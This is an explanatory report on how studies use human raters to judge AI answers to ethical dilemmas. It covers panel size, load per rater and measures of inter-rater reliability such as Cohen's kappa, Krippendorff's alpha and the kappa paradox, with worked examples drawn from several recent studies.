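# Human raters of AI answers to ethical questions: panel size, load per rater and inter-rater reliability

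## What raters are asked to judge, and how three studies set up their panels

In human evaluation of AI answers to ethical questions, people read what an AI system has written about a moral problem and judge how good it is. Most of the systems are large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that learn from enormous amounts of text and reply in ordinary prose. Researchers use the method to compare AI systems with each other or with human advisers. Because the raters' judgments are the data, the results depend on how many raters there are, who they are and what each one reads.

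*Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) tested OpenAI's model GPT-4 on 20 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", an advice column in the New York Times. In one, a man wonders whether to tell his spouse about a trust fund he has hidden, which pays $25,000 a month. The researchers reasoned that most ethical dilemmas have no single best solution, so they wanted to measure how useful the advice seems to the person facing the dilemma. Ideally they would have asked the letter-writers themselves, but the letters are anonymous, and each writer could have given only one opinion per piece of advice. They instead asked other people to imagine themselves in the letter-writer's position.

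In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that an evaluator who reads quickly may have trouble accepting an answer to which the columnist gave long and earnest thought. He thought it "wrongheaded" to treat the average verdict of casual crowd workers as more reliable than the columnist's own. This is a strong objection to concluding from such ratings that an AI's advice is morally better. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that people find the advice useful, because there the raters are reporting their own reaction.

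### Scoring one response or choosing between two

Raters usually do one of two tasks. In an absolute rating, the rater reads one answer and gives it a number, for example from 1 (not useful at all) to 7 (extremely useful). In a comparison, the rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Some researchers allow a tie. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues let raters answer "no preference".

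Only scores show how good a rater thinks an answer is. In a forced comparison, a rater who thinks both pieces of advice are dreadful still has to pick one, and the choice looks the same as a choice between two excellent pieces. But scores also depend on the rater's habits. Some raters score everything lower or higher than others do, a tendency researchers call severity. Comparisons largely avoid this problem because the same person judges both texts. They can also capture differences too small for a seven-point scale, since a rater who would give both answers a 5 may still prefer one.

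The price is reading time. In Terwiesch and Meincke's study, members of the public took a median of about 20 minutes to score roughly ten pieces of advice, and about 29 minutes to make roughly ten comparisons. The experts in the same study took about 32 and 39 minutes. (Business students took much the same time over either task, and it is hard to say why.)

Researchers also ask raters different questions. Terwiesch and Meincke asked only about usefulness, and conceded that some raters may have taken this to mean that the advice was actionable and others that it was compassionate. Aharoni and colleagues asked ten separate questions about each pair of texts, including which response the rater agreed with more and which responder was "more morally virtuous". The answers to such questions can differ, since a reader can find advice virtuous but useless, or agree with a conclusion but find the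 argument for it weak. Ten questions give a fuller picture than one, but require ten times as many answers from each person.

### The terms, and a running example

In this report, a scenario is a moral question or dilemma that a researcher puts to an AI system, and a response is one system's answer to one scenario. A rater is a person who judges responses, which the statistical literature calls "items", its general word for anything that people rate. A study's panel is all of its raters. "Ratings per response", often written K, is the number of different raters who judge each response. Load is how many responses one rater judges and how many questions the rater answers about each.

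Panel size and ratings per response are easy to confuse. When every rater has the same load and every response gets the same number of ratings, simple bookkeeping connects them:

panel size × responses per rater = number of responses × K = total ratings

In a hypothetical study, two AI systems each answer the same 20 scenarios, which makes 40 responses. The researcher can pay for 400 ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. Spread evenly, that is K = 400 / 40 = 10 ratings per response.

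The 400 readings can be divided among panels of different sizes. Ten raters could each judge all 40 responses, which is called a crossed design. Alternatively, 40 raters could judge ten responses each, or 400 raters could judge one each. Each response gets ten opinions regardless of panel size. But a harsh rater in the crossed design lowers both systems' scores alike, while with 400 raters judging one response each, the harsh ones may by chance judge more of one system's responses. If the researcher prefers comparisons, the 40 responses become 20 pairs, and 400 readings allow 200 comparisons, or ten per pair.

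### Ten pairs, and everyone reads them all

Aharoni and colleagues used a crossed design. They recruited American adults through Prolific, a paid-survey website, and sampled them to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 363 people who consented, 299 completed the survey. The researchers dropped 13 who failed an attention or comprehension check and analysed the remaining 286.

Each of the 286 raters read the same ten pairs of short passages, in random order. Both passages in a pair explained why a particular act, such as a man holding a passerby at gunpoint to get money for drugs, was or was not wrong. GPT-4 had written one and a university student the other. The raters answered the ten quality questions on every pair before the researchers told them that a computer had written some of the passages. Each rater therefore gave 100 answers about quality, for a total of 28,600.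 The raters then went through the pairs again, guessing which passage the computer had written, stating their confidence and giving a reason in their own words. Each rater received $3.

Raters judged GPT-4's passages better on almost every dimension, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness. They also identified which passages GPT-4 had written more often than expected by chance.

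The human passages were not an especially strong comparison. They came from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course, although the researchers chose the best ones using two trained raters' scores. GPT-4's passages were somewhat longer, averaging 405 characters against 324, and *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes the result to style. The study therefore shows that the public rated GPT-4's answers above good undergraduate answers on ten acts.

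The researchers set the panel size with a power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. It called for at least 197 people, and they aimed for 300 to allow for dropouts. The calculation was for the guessing task, not the quality ratings, and did not include the number of scenarios. With 286 opinions per pair, the panel's verdict on these ten pairs is very firm, but adding raters could not show whether another ten acts would have produced the same verdict.

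### Fifty dilemmas and 900 raters

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) tested AI against a stronger human opponent. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes two studies. In one, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by the older model GPT-3.5-turbo and by other members of the public, and scored the model's slightly higher. In the other, 900 people rated advice on 50 ethical dilemmas. The advice came from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, and from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes "The Ethicist".

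Raters found GPT-4o's advice more trustworthy, thoughtful, accurate and morally correct than Appiah's. Ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

The Decoder gives the total numbers of raters and dilemmas but not how many dilemmas each person rated. Without that number, readers can't work out how many people rated each piece of advice, which they need to know to judge how reliable its score is. If 900 people rated one dilemma each, every dilemma would have 18 raters. If they rated five each, it would have 90. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of what Dillion and colleagues did.

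Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that the dates of the columns in this comparison overlap at least partly with the period covered by GPT-4o's training data. The model may therefore have seen some of Appiah's answers before producing its own, and adding more raters would not reveal whether it had.

### Twenty dilemmas and three kinds of rater

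Meincke and colleagues' pilot study is the journal version of the experiment from Terwiesch and Meincke's working paper. The researchers used 20 columns published from May to August 2023, all later than the version of GPT-4 they tested. They showed the model one of Appiah's replies as a style guide and adjusted their instructions until its advice matched his in length and layout, so that raters would compare content more than presentation.

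Terwiesch and Meincke ran a new study because earlier panels had consisted of lay people, who might miss a subtle flaw in a model's reasoning, a concern close to Marcus's. They recruited three panels: 100 Prolific users, paid $15 each; unpaid MBA students at the Wharton School; and 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi), who received a $250 gift card for themselves or for a charity. The experts came mainly through the researchers' personal networks, which Terwiesch and Meincke acknowledge as a bias. Some people in each panel scored single pieces of advice from 1 to 7, while the others saw both pieces and chose the more useful. The researchers didn't tell anyone who had written what, and they discarded any response that took less than 20 seconds.

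The pilot found no significant difference between the scores for GPT-4's advice and Appiah's. In a regression that adjusted for how harsh each rater was and how hard each dilemma was, GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.48). In the comparisons, raters chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. This preference came mostly from the Prolific users, who chose it 59.6% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time and the MBA students 51.3%, and neither figure differs significantly from an even split.

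The table compares the three designs. The pilot figures are calculated from the participant and response counts in the working paper.

| Study and panel | Task | Raters | Load per rater | Ratings per response or pair | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharoni and colleagues, US adults | Comparison, 10 questions per pair | 286 | 10 pairs | 286 per pair | All raters judge the same pairs |
| Dillion and colleagues, second study | Ratings on several qualities, 50 dilemmas | 900 | No figure in The Decoder | Depends on load | No details in The Decoder |
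| Terwiesch and Meincke, Prolific users | Score from 1 to 7 | 50 | About 10 texts | 13.0 per text | Random dilemma, random author |
| Same study, MBA students | Score from 1 to 7 | 39 | About 6 texts | 5.8 per text | Random dilemma, random author |
| Same study, experts | Score from 1 to 7 | 6 | 10 texts | 1.5 per text | Random dilemma, random author |
| Same study, Prolific users | Comparison | 50 | About 10 pairs | 25.9 per pair | Random dilemma |
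| Same study, MBA students | Comparison | 51 | About 5 pairs | 13.2 per pair | Random dilemma |
| Same study, experts | Comparison | 12 | About 9 pairs | 5.5 per pair | Random dilemma |

### What the expert panel amounted to

The abstract of the published article correctly gives 187 participants for the pilot, but only six experts scored individual pieces of advice, which was the part of the study meant to answer doubts about lay raters. They gave 60 scores across 40 texts (one answer by Appiah and one by GPT-4 for each of 20 dilemmas), an average of 1.5 expert scores per text.

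With an average of 1.5 expert scores per text, some texts may have had none. Suppose each of the six experts drew ten of the 20 dilemmas at random and saw one of the two answers to each, also at random. Each expert would then have a one in four chance of seeing any particular text, and the chance that all six missed it would be 0.75^6, or about 18%. The expected number of texts with no expert score would be about seven out of 40, and about a third of the dilemmas would lack a score for at least one of their two answers.

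The experts' average scores were almost identical, 4.94 for Appiah and 4.92 for GPT-4. But with about 30 scores on each side and a standard deviation of about 1.35, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 0.7 points in either direction, treating the scores as independent. The study could easily have missed a real half-point advantage for either. The experts chose GPT-4's advice in 61 of 110 comparisons, but the confidence interval that Meincke and colleagues report corresponds to a true rate between about 34% and 75%. They write that their pilot "demonstrates" that ethics experts find a model's advice as valuable as a human expert's. The expert data are compatible with that, but also with a substantial preference for either the model's advice or the human's. The evidence for a tie comes mainly from the lay raters and the students.

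The count of 60 expert scores is uncertain. The working paper reports an average of 2.7 per dilemma, which implies 54 scores over 20 dilemmas, while 60 scores would average 3.0. Sixty is likelier, since six experts with ten dilemmas each would produce that total. The published article doesn't resolve the discrepancy because its counts of valid responses (110 from experts, 517 from Prolific users and 263 from MBA students) match the working paper's totals for the comparisons alone and leave out the scores. The two versions also differ on the number of participants. The article puts 11 experts in the comparison group where the working paper has 12, apparently because one of the 18 never replied, and it counts 69 MBA students where the working paper has 90. These differences don't change the picture much. With 54 scores, the average would be 1.35 per text.

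### Studies of newer models

Later models have superseded GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the results above show how people judged the AI advice of 2023 and 2024. The study designs have dated less, because researchers working with newer models face the same choices about panels.

In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 122B to read dilemmas with two options and propose two more: a compromise that kept something from both sides, and a "reframed" alternative that changed the terms of the conflict. Graduate students and people with graduate degrees wrote competing proposals. In head-to-head comparisons on 100 instances, GPT-5's compromises won 58.0% of their contests overall and the human ones 29.3%. For reframed alternatives, the figures were 67.7% and 23.7%. However, when raters considered only whether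 a reframed alternative was feasible, they preferred the human proposals to Qwen's, with win rates of 43.0% and 33.8%.

In another part of the study, people read 307 dilemmas with four options each and chose the most appropriate course of action. Five people judged each dilemma, for a total of 1,535 choices. The whole panel, including those who saw a two-option version, numbered 31, so the average load was at least 49 dilemmas per rater. Aharoni and colleagues, by contrast, had collected 286 opinions on each of ten pairs. Raters of the four-option dilemmas chose an added alternative about equally often whether a human (60.4%) or GPT-5 (62.2%) had written it, but this comparison is loose because the two kinds of alternative belonged to different dilemmas.

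*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (November 2026) used live conversations instead of written text. Participants talked to a human or AI adviser about how to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of adviser affected how they divided the money. Ratings alone would not have shown this lack of effect.

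Choi and colleagues asked specialists to fill in checklists, marking each criterion "Yes", "A bit" or "No". Two experts assessed the construction of 100 proposals, and philosophy specialists assessed the ethics of 80. On the checklist for duty-based ethics, GPT-5 scored 92.6 out of 100 and the human writers scored 76.9. Each final score is the average of two people's ratings, so a rater who is 20 points more lenient than a typical philosopher would raise it by ten points.

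## Agreement between raters and the coefficients that measure it

Each of Choi and colleagues' ethics scores rests on two people, and another two might have scored the proposals differently. To test for this, researchers have several people judge the same responses independently and then calculate a coefficient of agreement. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) cites a review of 43 such coefficients for unordered categories alone. Readers are most likely to see percent agreement, the various kappas and Krippendorff's alpha.

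### Percent agreement and the correction for chance

Percent agreement is the share of responses on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose two raters mark the same 100 AI responses as acceptable or not. They both accept 40, both reject another 40, and disagree on the other 20, with each rater accepting ten that the other rejects. Their percent agreement is 80%.

Percentages like this are hard to compare across studies because some agreement happens by chance, and the amount varies. Artstein and Poesio point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two raters choosing at random agree half the time with two categories and a third of the time with three. Chance agreement also rises when one category is more common than the others. If two raters each put 95% of items in the same category at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them, so an observed agreement of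 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

Most coefficients therefore have this form:

coefficient = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Ao is the observed agreement and Ae is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The coefficients differ mainly in how they define Ae.

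### Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa

Cohen's kappa is for two raters and unordered categories. Its chance agreement comes from how often each rater uses each category:

Ae = sum over categories of (first rater's share × second rater's share)

In the example, each rater accepts half the responses and rejects half. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

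Fleiss' kappa allows any number of raters. For each response, the researcher works out what share of the possible pairs of raters agree. With three raters, a unanimous response scores 1 and a two-to-one split scores 1/3. Ao is the average of these scores. Chance agreement comes from everyone's ratings pooled together:

Ae = sum over categories of (category's share of all ratings)²

Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of ratings for every response, but they can come from different people, since the calculation ignores who gave which rating. The name "kappa" is misleading because, as Artstein and Poesio explain, the coefficient extends the older Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa.

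When raters differ in severity, for example if one accepts 70 responses and the other 40, Cohen's kappa counts some of the resulting disagreement as expected, and so is higher than the pooled version, Scott's pi. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a disqualifying fault, because a gap in severity is a reason to trust the data less. Artstein and Poesio also prefer the pooled version for measuring reliability, but find that the difference is usually small. In their example of two people who agree on 70 of 100 items, Cohen's kappa is 0.348 and Scott's pi is 0.341.

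### Scales and missing ratings

Neither of these kappas suits a scale from 1 to 7, because a 5 against a 6 counts as heavily as a 1 against a 7. Weighted kappa, another coefficient for two raters, gives partial credit for near misses:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The researcher gives every pair of scores a weight, often the squared difference between them, so that a one-point gap has a weight of 1 and a six-point gap has a weight of 36. Observed disagreement is the average weight across the responses. Expected disagreement is the average weight if each rater had given the same scores but assigned them to the responses at random. It therefore depends on how often each rater gives each score, as chance agreement does in Cohen's kappa.

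Krippendorff's alpha has the same form but pools the ratings and allows any number of raters. Observed disagreement compares ratings of the same response, and expected disagreement compares all the ratings regardless of response. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) begins with two observers, Meg and Owen, who mark ten items as 0 or 1 and agree on six. Their observed disagreement is 0.4. Their 20 ratings include fourteen 0s and six 1s, so the expected disagreement, which is the probability that two ratings drawn at random from the pool differ, is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.4 / 0.442, or 0.095, which means that their 60 percent agreement is barely better than chance.

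For scores, the researcher replaces "same or different" with a distance, such as the squared difference. The choice of distance can change the result greatly. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five observers judged from 40 newspaper articles whether a political challenger looked like a sure loser, somewhat competitive, competitive or a likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 when the calculation used the order of the four labels and 0.48 when it ignored the order, because most disagreements were only one step apart. Readers need to know which distance the researchers used to interpret an alpha for a rating scale.

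Alpha also works when ratings are missing. In the hypothetical study with 40 responses and 400 ratings, a panel of 40 raters who judge ten responses each fills only a quarter of the 1,600 cells in a rater-by-response table. Alpha uses every pair of ratings that share a response (45 pairs for a response with ten ratings) and leaves out the empty cells. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, it is the only one of these coefficients that can handle missing ratings. For two raters giving numerical scores, alpha amounts to an intraclass correlation, which the next section explains.

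| Coefficient | Raters | Suitable data | Missing ratings | What counts as chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two | Categories | Not allowed | No correction |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Unordered categories | Not allowed | Each rater's own use of the categories |
| Fleiss' kappa | Any number | Unordered categories | Not allowed | All raters' use of the categories, pooled |
| Weighted kappa | Two | Ordered categories or scores | Not allowed | Each rater's own use of the scale |
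| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number | Categories or scores | Allowed | All raters' ratings, pooled |

### The kappa paradox

Now suppose that two raters who are more lenient judge 100 responses. Both accept 80, and each accepts 10 that the other rejects. Percent agreement is still 80%. But each rater accepts 90 responses, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11. Researchers call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox.

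| | Balanced raters | Lenient raters |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 40 | 80 |
| Both reject | 40 | 0 |
| Only one accepts | 10 + 10 | 10 + 10 |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement in Cohen's kappa | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| S | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Agreement on acceptances | 80% | 89% |
| Agreement on rejections | 80% | 0% |

Artstein and Poesio argue that the low value is justified because a reliable rater can tell one category from another, and raters who accept nearly everything can agree often without that ability. They show that when one category is rare, kappa is close to the share of one rater's verdicts in that category that the other rater also gives. For the lenient raters that share is zero, because whenever one of them rejected a response, the other accepted it.

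Kappa also depends on how the researcher labels the verdicts. Suppose the 100 items are pairs of texts by systems X and Y, and the lenient raters' "accept" stands for choosing X. Kappa is −0.11. If X's text appears on the left half the time, the researcher could instead record the same choices as "left" or "right". The 80 joint choices of X become 40 joint lefts and 40 joint rights, and kappa rises to 0.60. The higher figure reflects the raters' usual agreement on which of two texts is better, while the lower one reflects their disagreement about which pairs are exceptions to X's general lead. The higher figure is more useful for a study that compares two systems overall.

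### Proposed remedies and their problems

One remedy is to assume that every category is equally likely by chance. The resulting coefficient, S, is 0.60 for both sets of raters. But Hayes and Krippendorff object that unused categories inflate it. If the researcher adds an "undecided" option that nobody picks, chance agreement falls from a half to a third and S rises to 0.70, even though the verdicts are the same.

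The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed another coefficient, AC1. The reasoning is that raters know what they think of most items and guess only on the difficult ones, so only agreement between guesses is luck. AC1 estimates the amount of guessing from how evenly the raters use the categories. With two categories, if p is the average share of "accept" verdicts, then:

Ae = 2 × p × (1 − p)

For the balanced raters, the chance agreement in AC1 is 0.50, the same as in Cohen's kappa. For the lenient raters it is 0.18, so AC1 is (0.80 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or 0.76.

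That makes sense if the lenient raters read carefully and most of the responses really were acceptable. But two people who accepted 90% of responses at random, without reading any, would agree on about 82% of them and have an AC1 of about 0.78. The coefficient doesn't distinguish these cases, and its high value makes the raters look reliable in both.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) contains a fair example of the paradox. The study tested whether small changes in wording alter a model's verdict on everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". Another AI model rewrote the stories, and two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites. They agreed 98% of the time on whether a rewrite had changed the intended feature, yet kappa was 0.00. One reviewer had answered "yes" for all 100, and kappa is always zero when one rater uses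 a single category and the other uses two. The kappa is therefore no reason to doubt the rewrites.

The two reviewers agreed 75% of the time on whether a rewrite contained unintended changes, but kappa was −0.04. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the low kappas in general to the paradox, but that explanation is less convincing here. One reviewer answered "yes" for 19 rewrites and the other for 8. Since they disagreed on 25 rewrites, they both answered "yes" for only one, whereas two random selections of the same sizes would share 1.5 on average. AC1 would be about 0.67, which looks respectable even though the reviewers picked out almost entirely different rewrites.

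A more informative remedy is to report agreement on each category separately, which requires no theory of guessing. The lenient raters gave 180 acceptances between them, and 160 of those (89%) matched the other rater's verdict, but none of their 20 rejections did.

Researchers can also prevent the problem by including enough responses of each kind. Artstein and Poesio repeat Krippendorff's advice that every category should be common enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. The lenient raters each reject 10% of the 100 responses, so they would agree on one rejection by chance (10% × 10% × 100). Reaching five would take 500 responses, and adding some bad responses is usually cheaper than expanding the study that much.

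### Agreement in recent studies of moral judgment

The wording of the question can affect measured agreement more than the choice of coefficient does. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, a study of bias in language models, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) had three annotators label 100 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions. Fleiss' kappa was 0.32 when the annotators chose the action to take and 0.92 when they decided which action was better for a particular person in the story, leaving morality aside.

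In one dilemma, a teacher sees a colleague, who is also a close friend, bullying students. Silence is plainly better for the colleague, but a rater has to weigh the students against the friendship to decide whether the teacher should report the colleague.

The two kappas are comparable, because both questions had two answers and the published figures imply a chance agreement of about 50% for each. The kappa paradox therefore doesn't explain the gap between them. The pairwise percentages also imply that all three annotators agreed on which action was better for the person in 94 dilemmas, but on which action to take in only 49. Three people tossing coins would all agree in about 25. Shafiei and colleagues settled disagreements by majority vote, so just over half of their labels for the right action rest on a two-to-one split. They sensibly based their measure of bias on the label for personal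 benefit.

Kappa rose only to 0.36 after the annotators read what would go wrong under each option, and they were unanimous on three more dilemmas. Shafiei and colleagues attribute the low figures to the moral ambiguity of the dilemmas. Carelessness is unlikely to be the cause, because the same three people reached 0.92 on the same stories. A later section considers when disagreement is error and when it is a difference of moral view.

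Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two annotators classify the verdicts in free-form advice that language models had written about the Reddit conflicts. The categories were narrator at fault, other party at fault, everyone at fault, no one at fault, and no verdict. The annotators recorded the verdict in each answer, not their own view of the conflict. They agreed on 67.8% of 59 answers, with a kappa of 0.588.

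That percentage is almost the same as the 66% average agreement behind the kappa of 0.32 in the study by Shafiei and colleagues. The kappas differ because raters are less likely to agree by chance when they have five categories to choose from. The kappa of 0.588 implies chance agreement of about 22%, against 50% for a choice between two actions. A reader who saw only the percentages would think that the two tasks were equally hard.

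The 0.588 comes from an appendix. The main text gives a kappa of 0.57 and 66.1% agreement for a sample of 100 answers. A count out of 100 can't give 66.1%, but 39 out of 59 does, so both figures probably come from the smaller sample of 59. That sample included extra ambiguous answers by design, so agreement on an ordinary sample might well be higher.

Many of the disagreements were between neighbouring verdicts, such as "everyone is at fault" and "the narrator is at fault". When van Nuenen and Sachdeva reduced the five categories to two, based on whether the answer blamed the narrator at all, agreement rose to 88.7% and kappa to 0.76. Their raters agreed even more closely on whether a model's written reasoning contained any attempt to check its conclusion.

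| Study | What the raters decided | Raters | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafiei and colleagues | Which action to take, from the dilemma alone | 3 | 65–68% per pair | 0.32 |
| Shafiei and colleagues | Which action to take, after reading the consequences | 3 | 66–69% per pair | 0.36 |
| Shafiei and colleagues | Whether the story describes a person as good, bad or neutral | 3 | 83–89% per pair | 0.71 |
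| Shafiei and colleagues | Which action is better for that person | 3 | 94–98% per pair | 0.92 |
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Which of five verdicts a model's answer contains | 2 | 67.8% | 0.588 |
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Whether the answer blames the narrator | 2 | 88.7% | 0.76 |
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Whether the reasoning includes a check | 2 | 94.9% | 0.90 |

None of these raters scored the quality of moral advice, so the figures are only a rough guide to the agreement to expect in a study like Terwiesch and Meincke's. They suggest that raters will agree more on whether a response mentions the spouse's interests than on whether its advice is right. A researcher can nearly always raise kappa by asking a narrower, more factual question, but a checklist of what the advice mentions doesn't measure whether people find the advice right.

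### Where the cut-offs come from

Shafiei and colleagues call their kappas of 0.32 and 0.36 "moderate", but on the most familiar scale they are only "fair". Landis and Koch (1977) set out that scale in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They labelled negative values poor, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect.

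Landis and Koch gave no evidence for these boundaries, which they called "clearly arbitrary" and offered as benchmarks for discussing one example. In that example, a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans sorted the same patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same class for 64 of 149 Winnipeg patients and 33 of 69 New Orleans patients. The kappas are about 0.21 and 0.30, so both count as "fair", although the neurologists disagreed about more than half of the patients in each group.

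The statistician Douglas Altman adapted Landis and Koch's labels, calling kappa values of 0.61 to 0.80 "good" instead of "substantial". The guide *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives both sets of labels and warns that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment.

Researchers who code texts often use a stricter rule, in which a coefficient of at least 0.80 counts as reliable and one from 0.67 to 0.80 permits tentative conclusions. Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability Measurement without Limits* traces the 0.80 threshold to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, where Krippendorff observed that correlations between hand-coded variables "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is below 0.80. Carletta helped spread the rule to computational linguistics in 1996. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff was very cautious about 0.67 from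 the start, and by 2004 considered even 0.80 "a pretty low standard".

Krippendorff's rule is the better founded of the two because it connects the coefficient to the way random coding errors hide real correlations. But it concerns data where the analysis may have to rely on one person's coding. Studies of AI advice usually average several raters' scores, which partly cancels out random errors. A kappa of 0.40 between individual raters could therefore be enough for a large panel. The next section shows how to calculate this.

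Raters can also pass a threshold for agreement and still disagree about whether one system is better than another. Suppose the 100 responses that the balanced raters judged were 50 each from systems X and Y. One rater accepts 25 from each system and so finds no difference between them. The other accepts the same 25 from X plus ten more, but only 15 of the 25 from Y, and so finds X far better. They still agree on 80 responses, and kappa is still 0.60, as it would be if the 20 disagreements were unrelated to the systems.

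Reidsma and Carletta demonstrated a similar problem by simulation. They generated 3,000 items with known correct labels, changed some labels to imitate human errors, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. When the errors were random, the network learned the real pattern even from data with a low kappa. When the simulated coders overused one label, the network learned that habit as well, and testing it on their labels made it look more accurate than it was. This happened only below a kappa of about 0.55 when the real pattern was very strong, but it could happen even above 0.80 when the pattern was weak. They concluded that no single kappa threshold can work, and that researchers should look for patterns in the disagreements. For a comparison of AI systems, that means at least calculating each rater's result for each system.

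### How precise the coefficients are

Studies often print a kappa to two or three decimal places, which most samples are too small to justify. For two raters, the standard error, a measure of how much the figure would vary from sample to sample, is roughly:

standard error = √(Ao × (1 − Ao) / number of responses) / (1 − Ae)

For the balanced raters this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) / 0.5, or 0.08. The 95% confidence interval runs about two standard errors either way, from 0.44 to 0.76. In Landis and Koch's terms, the agreement could be anything from near the bottom of "moderate" to near the top of "substantial". With the 40 responses of the hypothetical study, the interval would be 0.35 to 0.85. To get it down to 0.05 either way, the two raters would have to judge about 980 responses. (The formula is unsafe for very lopsided verdicts like those of the lenient raters, because it treats chance agreement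 as known.)

A third rater narrows the interval somewhat. For the three annotators in the study by Shafiei and colleagues, the same kind of calculation gives an interval of about 0.19 to 0.45 around the kappa of 0.32. With only two annotators and the same rate of agreement, it would be 0.13 to 0.51. The interval around the 0.92 for the question of personal benefit is about 0.86 to 0.98, so the gap between that question and the moral one is far too large to be due to the choice of dilemmas. The rise from 0.32 to 0.36 after the annotators read the consequences could easily be due to that choice. For van Nuenen and Sachdeva's 0.588, with two raters and 59 answers, the interval is about 0.44 to 0.74.

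No simple formula gives a confidence interval for alpha, so Hayes and Krippendorff use bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the study's data and recalculates alpha each time. For the five observers and 40 newspaper articles, they got an interval of 0.71 to 0.81 around the alpha of 0.76. They put the chance that the true value was below 0.80 at about 95%, and the chance that it was below 0.70 at about 1%. The interval is probably too narrow, because their method draws from 239 pairs of judgments as if they were independent, although up to ten pairs come from the same article.

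All these intervals account for random variation in which items the researchers chose, but not in which people they recruited. With three annotators, one person with unusual moral views is in two of the three pairs and can lower the coefficient substantially. Adding more dilemmas would only give a more precise estimate of that person's disagreement with the others.

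## The reliability of one rater and of a panel's average

Raters can disagree about every score and still agree about which responses are better. Tinsley and Weiss (1975), in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, imagined three judges who score the empathy of ten counsellors from 1 to 9. The second judge always scores two points higher than the first, and the third two points higher than the second. No two judges give a counsellor the same score, but all three put the counsellors in the same order, with the same gaps between them. Tinsley and Weiss call these ratings low in agreement but high in reliability.

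Differences between judges matter only for some uses of the scores. They cancel out when the same judges rate two AI systems and the researcher compares only the averages. But if a company publishes only advice that scores 5 or more, whether a piece of advice is published could depend on which judge rated it.

### Where the variation in scores comes from

Researchers usually measure the reliability of numerical scores with an intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is a share of variance, which is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean:

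ICC = variance between responses / (variance between responses + error variance)

An ICC of 0.60 means that differences between responses account for 60% of the variation in scores, while raters and chance account for the rest.

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1963, provides a way to decide what counts as error. It splits each score into parts:

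score = overall average + quality of the response + severity of the rater + remainder

"Quality" here means only how far above or below average the response would score if every possible rater judged it. The remainder includes passing influences, such as tiredness, and a rater's reaction to a particular response. For example, a usually generous rater might hate any advice to keep a secret from a spouse. When each rater scores each response only once, researchers can't separate such reactions from passing influences.

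In the hypothetical study with 40 responses, suppose that the variance between responses is 0.4, the variance from severity is 0.5 and the remainder is 1.1. These figures are assumptions, but their total of 2.0 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, close to the 1.35 among the experts in Terwiesch and Meincke's study. The reliability of one rater then has two values:

counting severity as error: 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5 + 1.1) = 0.20

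ignoring severity: 0.4 / (0.4 + 1.1) = 0.27

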